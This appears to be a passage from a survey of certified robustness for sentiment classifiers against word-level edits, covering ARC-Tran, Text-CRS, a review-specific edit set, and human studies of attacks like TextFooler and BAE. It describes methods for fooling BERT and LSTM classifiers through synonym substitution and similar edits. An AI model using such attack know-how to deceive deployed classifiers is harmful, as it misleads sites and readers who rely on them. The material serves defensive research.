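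The other problem is that attention uses all the earlier words, not a single state. ARC-Tran could store a separate interval for each earlier word, but those intervals would not limit the total number of substitutions. For example, suppose the adversary may change the text "A B" by replacing either A with a or B with b, but not both. The first word's interval has to cover A and a, and the second's has to cover B and b, so together they also cover "a b", which needs two substitutions.

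The solution is to compute the weighted average one word at a time, storing only the latest average and total weight. Suppose three words have weights 1, 1 and 2, and values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. After the first word, the average is 0.2 and the total weight is 1. The second word brings the average to 0.3 and the total to 2. The third has half of the new total weight of 4, so the average becomes half of 0.3 plus half of 0.9, which is 0.6. Calculating the average in one go gives the same answer.

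In attention, the weight of word i is the exponential of a score sᵢ. If fᵢ is the average so far and gᵢ the logarithm of the total weight, the update is

fᵢ = vᵢ σ(sᵢ − gᵢ₋₁) + fᵢ₋₁ σ(gᵢ₋₁ − sᵢ),

where vᵢ is the value of word i and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The two σ terms are the shares of the new word and of all the earlier ones, and they add up to 1. With attention in this form, ARC can again join states by the number of edits used.

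Zhang and colleagues tested a small transformer on SST-2 with up to two duplications and two synonym substitutions:

| Training | Clean | Exhaustive | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.90% | 63.32% | 9.06% |
| Data augmentation | 80.51% | 67.33% | 8.95% |
| HotFlip | 79.79% | 71.22% | 14.22% |
| ARC-Tran | 79.19% | 72.71% | 64.80% |

The ARC-Tran network had 72.71% exhaustive accuracy, compared with 64.0% for the ARC-trained LSTM on the same kinds of edit. Most of that difference was there before any special training, since the normally trained transformer was already 8.2 points ahead of the normally trained LSTM. HotFlip training also did well this time, with exhaustive accuracy only 1.5 points below ARC-Tran's. As with the LSTMs, HotFlip and ARC training differ much more in how many sentences come with a proof of robustness.

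The tested network had one layer, two attention heads (separate attention calculations run in parallel) and no layer normalisation, a rescaling step found in ordinary transformers. Zhang and colleagues implemented only duplication and synonym substitution, so they did not test deletion, although their treatment of positions allows for it. Rewriting attention as a sequence of updates also makes it slower, because graphics processors can normally handle all the words at once.

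The main limit is depth, because the rewriting applies to only one layer, whose inputs are the words themselves. In a second layer, the input at each position is already an average over several words, so one edit can change many inputs at once. Even GPT-2 small, released in 2019, has 12 layers.

### Certificates that ignore word order

Random sampling avoids the depth problem because it needs only the classifier's output. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extended it from synonyms to deletion, insertion and reordering. Like SAFER, Text-CRS takes a vote over randomly changed copies of a review, but the random changes depend on the kind of edit the certificate should cover.

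To keep every text the same length, Text-CRS treats a deletion as replacing the word with a blank and then moving the blank to the end. The later words still shift, so Text-CRS shuffles all the words in every random copy. A text and a rearranged version of it then produce the same possible copies with the same probabilities, so the vote can't depend on the original order.

Each copy also has words replaced with blanks at random. In the tests, each word had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of being replaced. The published formula for the certificate is complicated, but a simpler argument shows why the vote can withstand deletions. Suppose each word has a 50% chance of becoming a blank, and 5% of the copies of the original review get the wrong label. If the adversary deletes two words, the copies of the shortened review look just like the quarter of the original's copies that had blanks in place of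 both words. At worst, all the wrong votes fall within that quarter, so 5/25, or 20%, of the shortened review's votes are wrong and the majority is still right. With four deletions, the matching share is only one sixteenth, and up to 80% of the votes could be wrong, so the argument no longer works.

Raising the chance of a blank extends the guarantee to more deletions, but leaves the classifier with less of the review to read. The shuffling has a price as well. These two sentences contain the same words:

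"The film is not dull but moving."

"The film is dull but not moving."

If two reviews contain the same words in a different order, a vote over fully shuffled copies of each must give them the same label, apart from sampling error, even when one is praise and the other a complaint.

This seems to matter little on long reviews. Zhang and colleagues used BERT and a bidirectional LSTM. They tested 500 IMDB reviews with 100,000 copies of each, and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. The table gives the certified accuracy for the lowest and highest levels of random change:

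| Edit | LSTM, low | LSTM, high | BERT, low | BERT, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 86.0% | 84.8% | 91.4% | 89.2% |
| Insertion | 82.2% | 71.4% | 90.8% | 84.0% |
| Reordering | 88.8% | 83.4% | 92.2% | 91.8% |

The high level of reordering shuffles the whole review, and BERT still reached 91.8%, compared with 91.52% clean accuracy under normal training on unedited reviews. A long review usually contains enough praise or criticism for a classifier to do without word order, but a single sentence from SST-2 may not. Text-CRS has no results on SST-2.

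The main drawback of these figures is that the number of edits they cover isn't stated. Zhang and colleagues also plot certified accuracy against the number of deletions allowed, and it declines as that number rises, then drops abruptly to zero. The 91.4% for deletion therefore can't be compared with ARC's 72.5% on SST-2, which covers exactly two deletions and two substitutions.

For insertion, Text-CRS adds random noise to the embeddings and expresses its guarantee as a distance in embedding space, not a number of words. At a distance of 2, Zhang and colleagues estimate that BERT could withstand about 53% of insertions drawn from a word's five nearest neighbours, but only 11% of those drawn from the nearest 50. Word duplication is a kind of insertion, but this result doesn't translate into a budget for Dup.

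Text-CRS was also tested on texts that published attacks had already altered to fool the ordinary classifiers. One of these attacks, InputReduction, removes the least important words one at a time. Text-CRS correctly labelled and certified 77.0% of the shortened IMDB reviews with the LSTM and 82.8% with BERT. SAFER correctly labelled 68.8% and 70.6%, without a certificate. The certificate covers further edits to the shortened review, but it doesn't prove that the original review was safe from the attack.

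Zhang and colleagues used ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to check whether each edited text was similar in meaning to its original. For IMDB, it rated 85% of the reviews with added synonyms as similar, 73% of those shortened by InputReduction and 60% of those with reordered words. These figures don't show how many reviews still deserved their labels, because an edit can change a review's meaning without changing its sentiment, and GPT-3.5 is no substitute for a panel of readers.

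ARC certified LSTMs against word deletions and duplications two years before Text-CRS. Text-CRS overlooks this work when it claims to be the first method to certify insertion, deletion and reordering, but it did add a way to certify models as large as BERT. Certification by sampling doesn't require shuffling, since the random deletions in *AdaptDel* can leave the remaining words in order.

### An exact answer for one attention head

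*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that, for one attention head and a fixed list of substitutes for each word, a program can find the worst combination of substitutes to any desired precision without trying them all. This avoids both the loose intervals of ARC-Tran and the risk of a wrong answer from a vote over random copies.

The head's output, read as a single number, is a weighted average. If word j has weight wⱼ and value hⱼ, the output is Σ wⱼhⱼ / Σ wⱼ. The weights also depend on the query, which comes from the word whose output the head is computing. Suppose for now that this word stays the same. To find out whether any combination of substitutes can raise the output to λ, the program checks whether

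Σ wⱼ(hⱼ − λ) ≥ 0

is possible. Each term depends on one word only, so the program can pick the best substitute for each word separately and add up the results.

Suppose there are two words with two choices each. The first word can have weight 2 and value −1, or weight 1 and value 0. The second can have weight 1 and value 1, or weight 3 and value 0.5. For λ = 0.4, the best terms are −0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 0.2, so the output can exceed 0.4. For λ = 0.6, they are −0.6 and 0.4, which add up to −0.2, so the output can't reach 0.6. For λ = 0.5, they are −0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 0, so the largest possible output is 0.5. Checking all four combinations confirms this.

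If the query word has substitutes too, the program repeats the search for each of them. A 20-word sentence with three choices per word has about 3.5 billion versions, but the program needs fewer than 200 weights. The adversary may replace any number of words. A limit would be easy to add, since for each λ the program could make only the most damaging replacements, up to that limit.

Edits that change the length are harder to include because Ataei's result assumes that every word keeps its position. In a head that ignored word order, deletion would be one more choice for a stop word, with a weight of zero. But when the embeddings include position numbers, each deletion changes the weights and values of all the later words, so the terms are no longer independent.

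Even for synonyms, a whole classifier is much harder to analyse than one head. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, with other operations between them. The most damaging substitutions for one head may be harmless for the next, so adding up each head's worst case could describe an attack that no single text could carry out. Beyond the first layer, the inputs are no longer words from a list. Interval methods describe these inputs with boxes, and Ataei proves that finding a head's exact worst case over boxes is NP-hard, even with only two words, if the query can vary, so no efficient method is known.

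The result for listed substitutes is mathematical. The paper's experiments allow small continuous changes to the inputs of GPT-2's heads, one head at a time, and use no movie reviews or synonym lists. Ataei leaves certification through several layers to future work.

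## An edit set written for movie reviews

Word duplication and stop-word deletion apply to any English text. In the appendix to their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues also defined a set of edits, S_review, for movie reviews alone. They looked for phrases that occur very often in the training reviews and wrote rules for varying them. These edits are closer than the general ones to the way reviewers write, so they are a good test of the claim that small word edits are a natural threat model for reviews.

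### The rules

S_review combines five transformations:

| Transformation | Budget |
|---|---|
| Exchange "this is", "this 's", "it is" and "it 's" for one another | 1 |
| Exchange "the movie", "the film", "this movie", "this film", "a movie" and "a film" for one another, or do the same with "the movies", "the films", "these movies" and "these films" | 1 |
| Delete "one of" from "one of the most ..." or "one of the ...est" | 1 |
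| Double a question mark or an exclamation mark | 1 |
| Replace a word with a synonym | 2 |

The space in "it 's" is there because the classifier treats "'s" as a separate word.

Singular and plural phrases are in separate groups, so "the film" can't become "the films". This protects the grammar, but it also rules out some harmless edits that fool classifiers. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) gives the example "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". A BERT-based classifier changed the sentence's label from negative to positive when "films" replaced "film".

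Earlier researchers also used replacement rules but found them differently. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) describes a 2018 method by Ribeiro and colleagues that starts from a classifier's mistakes. A program paraphrases a sentence until the predicted label changes, then turns the change into a general rule, such as replacing "what" with "which" before a noun. It discards rules that alter the meaning and gives priority to those that cause many errors without overlapping. A person then picks out the rules that reveal real bugs. Zhang and colleagues chose their phrases by how often reviewers use them, so S_review is less tailored to the faults of one classifier.

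### Editing one review

Take this invented review:

"This is one of the most charming films of the year, and the movie never drags!"

Suppose the only entries in the synonym list that apply are "delightful" for "charming" and "lags" for "drags". The table shows some of the possible edits one at a time.

| Edit | Meaning | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| "This is" becomes "It is" | unchanged | correct |
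| "This is" becomes "This's" | unchanged | rare in writing |
| "the movie" becomes "this film" | unchanged | correct |
| "the movie" becomes "a movie" | no longer clearly about this film | correct but odd |
| "one of" disappears | stronger praise | wrong: "This is the most charming films" |
| "!" becomes "!!" | more emphatic | informal |
| "charming" becomes "delightful" | almost unchanged | correct |

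The adversary can choose among four forms of the opening phrase and six forms of "the movie", keep or delete "one of", and double the exclamation mark or leave it alone. That gives 4 × 6 × 2 × 2 = 96 combinations. Each of the two synonyms can be used or not, so S(x) has 96 × 4 = 384 members. One of them contains all six edits:

"It's the most delightful films of the year, and a movie never lags!!"

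It is bad English, but still obviously a positive review.

Deleting "one of" causes the most trouble. The plural noun that usually follows "one of the most" no longer fits after the deletion. The edit works better when there is no such noun, as when "one of the funniest of the year" becomes "the funniest of the year". It normally strengthens the opinion, except after "not". "This is not one of the best" is a fairly clear criticism, while "This is not the best" could describe a decent film. The spelling pattern "...est", read literally, matches "best" but not "worst".

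The other exchanges have exceptions too. "It 's" can stand for "it has", so "it 's been done before" can become "it is been done before". "A trip to the movies" can become "a trip to these films". These errors are awkward, but they don't turn praise into criticism.

### Results on SST-2

Zhang and colleagues trained four LSTMs and tested them against S_review. All figures are percentages of the SST-2 test set.

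| Training | Clean | Under HotFlip | Exhaustive | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 83.9 | 72.4 | 71.0 | 21.0 |
| Data augmentation | 79.2 | 72.5 | 71.7 | 30.5 |
| HotFlip | 79.6 | 74.3 | 72.9 | 34.5 |
| ARC | 82.3 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 74.2 |

The normally trained network labels 12.9% of the sentences correctly as written but gets at least one version edited with S_review wrong. The corresponding figures were 15.7% for stop-word deletion with synonyms and 29.5% for word duplication with synonyms, so S_review is a weaker attack than the general sets. Its phrase rules apply only to sentences that contain one of the phrases, and many SST-2 sentences probably don't. That may also be why ARC can certify 21.0% of sentences for the normally trained network, compared with at most 4.6% on the general sets.

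ARC training raised exhaustive accuracy by 6.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.6. Data augmentation raised exhaustive accuracy by just 0.7 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.7. On the general edit sets, augmentation never lowered this kind of network's clean accuracy by more than 0.6 points, so ARC's lead here may partly reflect an unusually poor result for this one augmented network.

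Zhang and colleagues did not test the phrase rules alone, so the results don't separate their effect from that of the synonyms. In a roughly comparable experiment, an LSTM trained with ARC against three synonym substitutions alone had 77.9% exhaustive and 73.3% certified accuracy, almost the same as the results for S_review. The phrase rules, which are the part of S_review written specially for movie reviews, may therefore add little difficulty and matter less than the two ordinary synonym substitutions.

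Zhang gives the same S_review figures in his 2024 thesis. But he revised the certified accuracy of the ARC-trained LSTM for word duplication with synonyms from 55.4% to 58.7%, because the original program had included some texts with a third duplication.

### Coarse labels and opinion words

One argument for treating these edits as a natural threat model is that the reviews have only two labels, positive and negative, so an edit can weaken or strengthen an opinion considerably without making the original label wrong. *Model Robustness with Text Classification* (2020) lists replacements that changed a classifier's predicted label, including "good" to "fantastic" and "nice" to "good" before a noun. These replacements change the strength of the praise, but a positive review should stay positive.

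That reasoning depends on how a site uses the classifier. If the site needs star ratings, "good" and "fantastic" may deserve different labels. Zhang and colleagues' results on the five-label version of the treebank fit this concern. With up to two stop-word deletions and two duplications, the normally trained Tree-LSTM lost about half of its correct answers, while the ordinary LSTM, with two labels, lost less than a quarter. But the two networks also differ, and a classifier with five labels has more boundaries near which it can err, so some of the extra failures may not be reasonable changes of label.

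The next premise is that a few opinion words carry most of a review's sentiment. If "charming" stays, changing "the movie" to "this film" should make no difference. This justifies the phrase rules well, but it is a weak justification for synonym substitution, which can replace the opinion words themselves. *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack & Adversarial Training* (2022) includes an IMDB review in which "a very good film" became "a very right film", losing almost all of the praise. In another example, the substitutes for "looks" include "glances", "peeks" and "expects", and "The film looks great" became "The film expects great". That sentence makes no sense, but "great" still makes the opinion clear.

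The meaning of an opinion word also depends on the words around it. The same review says that the film "isn't too terribly original". Separately, "original" is praise and "terribly" sounds like criticism, but here "terribly" only means "very", and "isn't" makes the phrase a mild complaint. An edit that leaves the adjectives unchanged can still change the opinion by altering nearby words, as stop-word deletion can when its list includes negations.

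### How reviewers write

Edits that people already make are more reasonable to test than changes no one would write. Reviewers call the same work a "film" in one sentence and a "movie" in the next, and they drop small words in hurried comments. Zhang and colleagues note that movie reviewers often repeat question and exclamation marks.

However, people repeat things for a reason. "A long, long film" complains more about the length than "a long film" does, and a second exclamation mark makes praise or anger stronger. With two labels this is usually harmless. General word duplication is riskier because it can double any word:

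"The film is not funny."

"The film is not not funny."

The second sentence means that the film is at least somewhat funny. S_review avoids this by duplicating only punctuation. This also rules out "the the", which is a fairly common typing error but not a way to add emphasis.

Two phrases can also be frequent without being interchangeable. "The film" and "a film" are both common in reviews, but usually in different places. S_review can change "This is a film about grief" to "This is this film about grief", which is unnatural even though "a film" and "this film" are both natural phrases.

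### Access to the classifier

Anyone can make these edits, but most of the attacks described so far used the classifier's confidence or gradients to choose among them. If only one of the 384 versions of the sample review fooled a classifier, a writer choosing at random would have a 1 in 384 chance of picking it.

One way around this is to query a public service. *FastWordBug* (2020) reports an attack on the sentiment-analysis service ParallelDots that modified some words in a movie review and changed its label from negative (68.90% confidence) to positive (54.40% confidence). The other way is to find rules on one classifier and use them on another. *Model Robustness with Text Classification* does this by turning successful edits into general rules and applying them to every matching phrase. At least one rule changes the meaning of the text, replacing "first" with "second".

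In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that if an attacker follows a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the defender's model, the outputs follow a particular distribution, so the defender can collect samples and train on them. For example, if spammers always replace "good" with "fantastic", a site that notices can add such reviews to its training data. Defending against every member of S(x) makes most sense when the attacker can adapt to the classifier, which usually requires some access to it.

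### A set that can be listed

Finally, S_review is practical because researchers can write it down, check every member for a short sentence, and state exactly what a certificate covers. They could not do this for a vague instruction such as "any text with the same meaning".

Listing the edits also makes some of them easy to undo. Before classification, a program could replace all four opening phrases with "it is", give the singular and plural film phrases one form each, remove "one of" wherever the deletion rule applies, and reduce repeated question or exclamation marks to one. The classifier would then receive the same text for the original and its phrase-edited versions. When Jia and colleagues merged synonyms in this way, "good" and "bad" ended up in the same group, but the phrase groups in S_review can't grow like that because each is a fixed list of at most six members. The classifier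 would then need to be robust only to synonym substitutions. Merging "a film" with "the film" would lose some information, but probably little that matters to sentiment.

But an edit set that is easy to check may leave out edits an attacker would make. A certificate for S_review covers replacing "the movie" with "this film", but it covers "this picture" only if the synonym list includes it. It also doesn't cover deleting the whole sentence and writing another.

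### A hostile writer

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attackers by what they can change. An attacker who must start from a given text and keep its content makes a "content-preserving perturbation". An attacker who can submit anything that delivers a particular message produces a "content-constrained input". S_review fits the first kind of attacker, but an attacker writing their own review is usually the second kind, because they don't start from a given text.

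The writer's goal also matters. Someone who wants to raise a film's score doesn't need synonym substitution, because they can post a glowing review and the classifier will correctly label it positive. Gilmer and colleagues similarly point out that a person who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes less skill than designing a subtle pattern of stickers.

Word edits become useful if the writer wants people and the classifier to disagree. On a site that automatically hides negative reviews, for example, a disappointed viewer might want a review that readers recognise as negative but the classifier labels positive. Even then, the edits need not be small. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who stream pay-per-view boxing matches illegally and crop or re-film the picture to avoid detection. People watching these streams put up with obvious changes because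 they want to see the fight. Readers looking for an honest opinion would probably forgive clumsy wording too.

The viewer could also write several complete reviews and keep whichever one the classifier gets wrong. The normally trained LSTM mislabels 16.1% of unedited SST-2 sentences. If each draft independently had the same chance of being mislabeled, ten drafts would give the viewer about an 83% chance of at least one error. One person's drafts would resemble each other, so the true chance might be lower, but this attack needs no synonym list or budget.

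A fixed starting text is more plausible when the attacker is not the author. For example, a distributor might change a few words in critics' reviews before republishing them, and want the reviews to stay recognisable. Limits on the number of edits can also have a practical basis. Gilmer and colleagues mention earlier work on spam that restricted how many features an attacker could change and gave a realistic reason for the limit. They ask for at least one convincing example for each set of rules that researchers study as a security problem, and there is none for a limit of two synonyms and one exclamation mark.

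In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) make the related complaint that many language research papers mix security with other purposes, such as evaluating models or producing training data. They argue that work on security should use security tasks and consider what real attackers want, and they released a collection of datasets, Advbench, for this purpose. For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people and concluded that existing word attacks are impractical where people, such as moderators, check the text.

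Two large collections of altered text contain no record of anyone using synonym substitution, stop-word deletion or word duplication to mislead a working review classifier. *TCAB* (2022) has more than 1.5 million successful adversarial texts from sentiment and toxic-speech datasets, but twelve attack programs generated all of them. *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) extracts more than 600,000 altered spellings from text written by people, but these are changes to characters, not synonym substitutions or deleted stop words. The ParallelDots attack was a demonstration by researchers. The threat remains hypothetical, though the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that such attacks never happen, because they could easily go unnoticed.

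### Ordinary variation in wording

The same edits look more natural as ordinary variation in wording than as the work of an attacker. Two people with the same opinion may write "this film is dull" and "the movie is boring", and a classifier should treat the two sentences alike. S(x) then represents the different ways someone might have written the review, which calls for a different test.

Against a hostile writer, one bad version is enough, so the appropriate measure is exhaustive accuracy. For ordinary variation, what matters is how often people would write each version. If p(z | x) is the probability of the wording z for the review x, the average accuracy on that review is

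Σ p(z | x) × [F(z) = y], summed over all z in S(x),

where the bracket is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The classifier's overall score is the mean over all the test reviews.

A classifier that mislabels four of the 384 versions of the sample review scores zero for that review on the exhaustive test. If all versions were equally likely, its average accuracy would be 380/384, or 99%. But "It's" is far more common than "This's", and hardly anyone would make all six edits at once. A fair average, which Zhang and colleagues don't report, would need weights based on real reviews, perhaps from the same phrase counts they used to choose their rules.

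Their results still set a lower bound on average accuracy over S_review. If a network labels every version of a review correctly, its average for that review is 100% however the versions are weighted. Average accuracy over S_review must therefore be at least 71.0% for the normally trained network and 77.1% for the one trained with ARC. These two figures don't show which network has the higher average.

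Clean accuracy may be a better guide, because the test sentences already contain "film", "movie", "it's" and "this is" in roughly the proportions that reviewers use. If the edited versions resembled ordinary reviews, average accuracy over them should be close to clean accuracy, which is 83.9% with normal training and 82.3% with ARC. A site operator worried about hostile edits from this set would choose the ARC-trained network, but one who only wanted the most correct labels on everyday reviews might do better with the normally trained one. Clean accuracy does not show whether two reviews that express the same opinion in different words get the same label. Testing that would require comparing pairs of equivalent reviews directly.

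## How people read the edited reviews

Only readers can judge whether an edited review still deserves its original label. In 2018, Alzantot and colleagues took 100 reviews that their genetic attack had edited and asked 20 volunteers to label them positive or negative. Of the volunteers' answers, 92.3% matched the original sentiment.

That figure is a share of answers, although the abstract presents it as a share of reviews. If the other 7.7% of answers were all about the same few reviews, the attack actually changed the sentiment of about eight reviews. If one or two volunteers disagreed about each of many reviews, the attack may not have changed the sentiment of any. Alzantot and colleagues give no figure for unedited reviews, some of which the volunteers would presumably have mislabelled too.

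The volunteers then rated how much each edited review differed from its original, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, only slightly below the midpoint of 2.5, although Alzantot and colleagues call the difference between the reviews small.

### People as attackers

People might choose better substitutes than a program. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) hired 43 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and gave each four IMDB reviews to attack. Technical errors ruined two attempts, leaving 170 attempts.

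The participants could replace words but not add or remove any. The classifier was a RoBERTa model (a relative of BERT) with 93.8% accuracy on unedited reviews. The participants' screen coloured each word by its importance to the classifier and showed the new prediction after every round of changes. They had to try at least 15 rounds per review. In a practice task with no other rules, they changed the label of 86% of the reviews. When they also had to preserve the meaning and grammar, they changed the label of 48.8%. Researchers with experience in language processing did worse.

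Mozes and colleagues ran four attack programs on the same 170 reviews. BAE, the particle swarm with sememes, and a faster version of the genetic attack have already come up. The fourth, TextFooler, replaces the most important words first and takes its substitutes from a counter-fitted embedding. Other people then rated the results for sentiment and naturalness on five-point scales, and each text received between three and four ratings on average.

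One negative review recommends a film as a cure for sleeplessness and calls it "one of the dullest movies" the writer has seen. A participant changed "dullest" to "simplest", along with several other words, and the classifier's label became positive. Three of the programs needed only that one word:

| Attacker | "dullest" became | Sentiment (1 = very negative) | Naturalness (5 = very natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
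| None | dullest | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Person | simplest | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| TextFooler | neatest | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Particle swarm | deepest | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| BAE | liest | 1.0 | 3.7 |

None of these words is a synonym of "dullest", and "neatest" is praise. The readers still had no doubt that the writer disliked the film, because the rest of the review makes it obvious. In a one-sentence review, "one of the neatest movies I've ever seen" would be a compliment. The genetic attack failed on this review and damaged the English far more, turning "pop in this movie" into "dad in this movie". Readers rated its version 1.5 for naturalness.

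Over the whole sample, participants were poor at preserving sentiment. Readers agreed with the original label for only 58% of the reviews where participants fooled the classifier, compared with 90% of those where they failed. So in many of the apparent successes, the participant had changed the review's opinion and the classifier's new label was correct. Watching a confidence score and looking for words that move it probably leads to this, because making a review more positive is the surest way to get it classified as positive.

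Mozes and colleagues compared naturalness only for the edited reviews that had kept their sentiment. The successful human edits lowered the average rating by 0.50 points and TextFooler's by 0.67. BAE and the particle swarm lowered it by about 0.2, while the genetic attack's successes scored slightly higher than the originals. None of the differences between people and programs was statistically significant, but the groups were small. Only about 48 of the human attacks both changed the label and kept the sentiment, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

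The human attackers needed an average of 10.9 queries to the classifier for a valid success, compared with 293 for BAE and more than 140,000 for the particle swarm. Mozes and colleagues conclude that people are much more efficient, but they left out the queries used to colour the words by importance. Measuring each word's importance takes one query, so a 200-word review would add about 200.

### Correcting a success rate

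An attack's success rate normally counts every change of label, including those where the sentiment changed too and the classifier was right. Without those cases, the corrected rate is

(label changes − label changes where the sentiment also changed) / attacks attempted.

Suppose someone attacks 100 reviews that a classifier labels correctly, and the label changes for 80 of them. Readers judge that 20 of those 80 now express the opposite opinion, so the classifier was right to change their labels. Correcting for this lowers the attack's success rate from 80% to (80 − 20)/100, or 60%, and raises accuracy under attack from 20% to 40%. The share of label changes that are real errors is 60/80, or 75%.

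The corrected rate depends on what readers are asked. If they say only that the meaning has changed, the review may still be just as negative as before. Suppose the opinion changed in only 8 of the 20 reviews. The corrected rate is then 72% if the edits only have to preserve the opinion, and 60% if they have to preserve the full meaning.

Readers also disagree with some labels before any edit. If they would reject the labels of 9 of the 80 original reviews, and still reject them after the edits, then the edits caused only 11 of the 20 disagreements. Subtracting only those 11 gives 69%. A study therefore also needs ratings of the unedited reviews, preferably from people who have not seen the edited ones.

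Even a careful correction can understate how vulnerable the classifier is. Most attack programs stop at the first edit that changes the label. For the 20 discarded reviews, another edit might have fooled the classifier without changing the sentiment, but the program had already stopped. So the 60% is a lower limit on the share of reviews with at least one valid attack in the perturbation set.

Applied to the results of Mozes and colleagues, the correction changes the ranking. The last column here is the product of the other two:

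| Attacker | Label changed | Sentiment kept, among those | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| Particle swarm | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |

With the corrected figures, people drop from third place to last. These figures are approximate and may be a little high, because Mozes and colleagues left out 80 texts with an average sentiment rating of exactly 3. If readers find a negative review neutral after editing, its negative label arguably no longer fits.

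### Shorter reviews and suspicious readers

TextFooler's 92% concerns whole reviews, where one odd word has plenty of others to outweigh it. Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of at most 50 words, from IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and the business-review site Yelp. They ran nine attacks against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and collected 3,168 edited texts. In the first part of the survey, each of the 378 participants saw five edited texts mixed with five unrelated originals, labelled their sentiment, and said whether a person had written each one or a computer had altered it. The table covers the originals and six of the attacks:

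| Text | Readers chose the original label | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Genetic (faster version) | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |

Across all nine attacks, readers chose the original label 71.9% of the time. They rejected it the other 28.1% of the time, but they also rejected the label of 11.2% of the unedited texts, so the edits account for about 17 percentage points. Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the full 28.1% to edits that changed people's understanding of the text.

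Readers suspected BAE's texts of being edited less often than those of most other attacks, but the sentiment labels they gave these texts were little better than guesses. BAE's substitutes usually fit the sentence even when they reverse the opinion, so readers have little reason to suspect an edit.

BAE preserved the original sentiment in 82% of its successful edits in the study by Mozes and colleagues, compared with 55.4% in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Two likely reasons are differences in text length and in how the ratings were counted. Mozes and colleagues averaged several ratings per text, which cancels out some individual mistakes, while Dyrmishi and colleagues counted single answers.

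When readers suspected that a text had been altered, they picked out 45% of the altered words. In a separate task, where they were told how many words had changed, they found 52%. These figures probably exaggerate what an ordinary reader would notice. The questionnaire began by explaining what computer-altered text was, and people who are looking for tampering will see more of it. The sample also gave equal weight to light and heavy edits, up to 40% of the words, and suspicion rose with the number of altered words. That number did not measurably affect whether readers kept the original label.

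One result looks wrong. Participants apparently suspected texts less often when they had noticed grammatical errors (44.6%) than when they had not (73.0%). But the survey question was whether the text respected the rules of grammar. If Dyrmishi and colleagues counted "yes" answers as reports of errors, the finding reverses, and participants suspected texts more often when they noticed errors, as expected. The same mistake would explain why readers seemed to find fewer errors in heavily edited texts, where an automatic checker found more. The published paper doesn't show how the answers were counted, so its claim that grammar has no bearing on suspicion needs checking against the raw answers.

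### Same label, different meaning

Keeping the same label is a low standard, and Morris and colleagues applied a higher one to the genetic attack and TextFooler in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They showed people the original and edited texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They collected ten answers on each of 100 successful attacks for every combination of method and dataset.

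TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both well below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues set. Judging by the 92.3%, readers mostly recognise the original opinion in a review edited by the genetic attack, but they don't accept that the review means the same thing. Morris and colleagues add that people answer generously when asked whether two texts are "similar", as in the 2018 study, because the texts share most of their words.

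They then built a stricter version of TextFooler. It required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new words, up from 0.5, and of at least 0.98 between the two texts as a whole. They chose both limits from people's ratings. A grammar checker, LanguageTool, also had to find no new errors. Against BERT, the effect was drastic:

| | TextFooler | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Success on IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
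| Success on MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Meaning preserved, IMDB (out of 5) | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Meaning preserved, MR (out of 5) | 3.37 | 4.18 |

The limit on word similarity accounted for most of the drop in the attack's success rate. On IMDB, removing only that limit raised the rate to 87.1%, while removing only the grammar check raised it to just 15.0%.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) reached an even harsher verdict using news stories and Yelp reviews in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. In their most useful test, they showed crowd workers 100 single substitutions from each of four attacks, with a few words of context on either side. They counted a substitution as valid if its average score was above 5 on a seven-point scale, where 5 meant "somewhat agree" that the meaning survives. The share of valid substitutions was 24% for TextFooler,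 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-ATTACK and 3% for BAE.

An attack usually replaces several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted it as valid only if every replacement was valid. If each replacement is valid with probability q, independently of the others, an attack with i replacements is valid with probability qⁱ. For TextFooler, this probability is 24% with one replacement, about 6% with two and 1.4% with three. They averaged over the numbers of words the attacks replaced and estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve the meaning.

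Hauser and colleagues' estimate doesn't contradict the finding that 93% of the IMDB reviews TextFooler successfully attacked kept their sentiment. Replacing "dullest" with "neatest" would surely make the whole attack fail their test, although every reader could still see that the review was negative. For a sentiment classifier, their estimate is therefore little help in judging how many of the labels were wrong.

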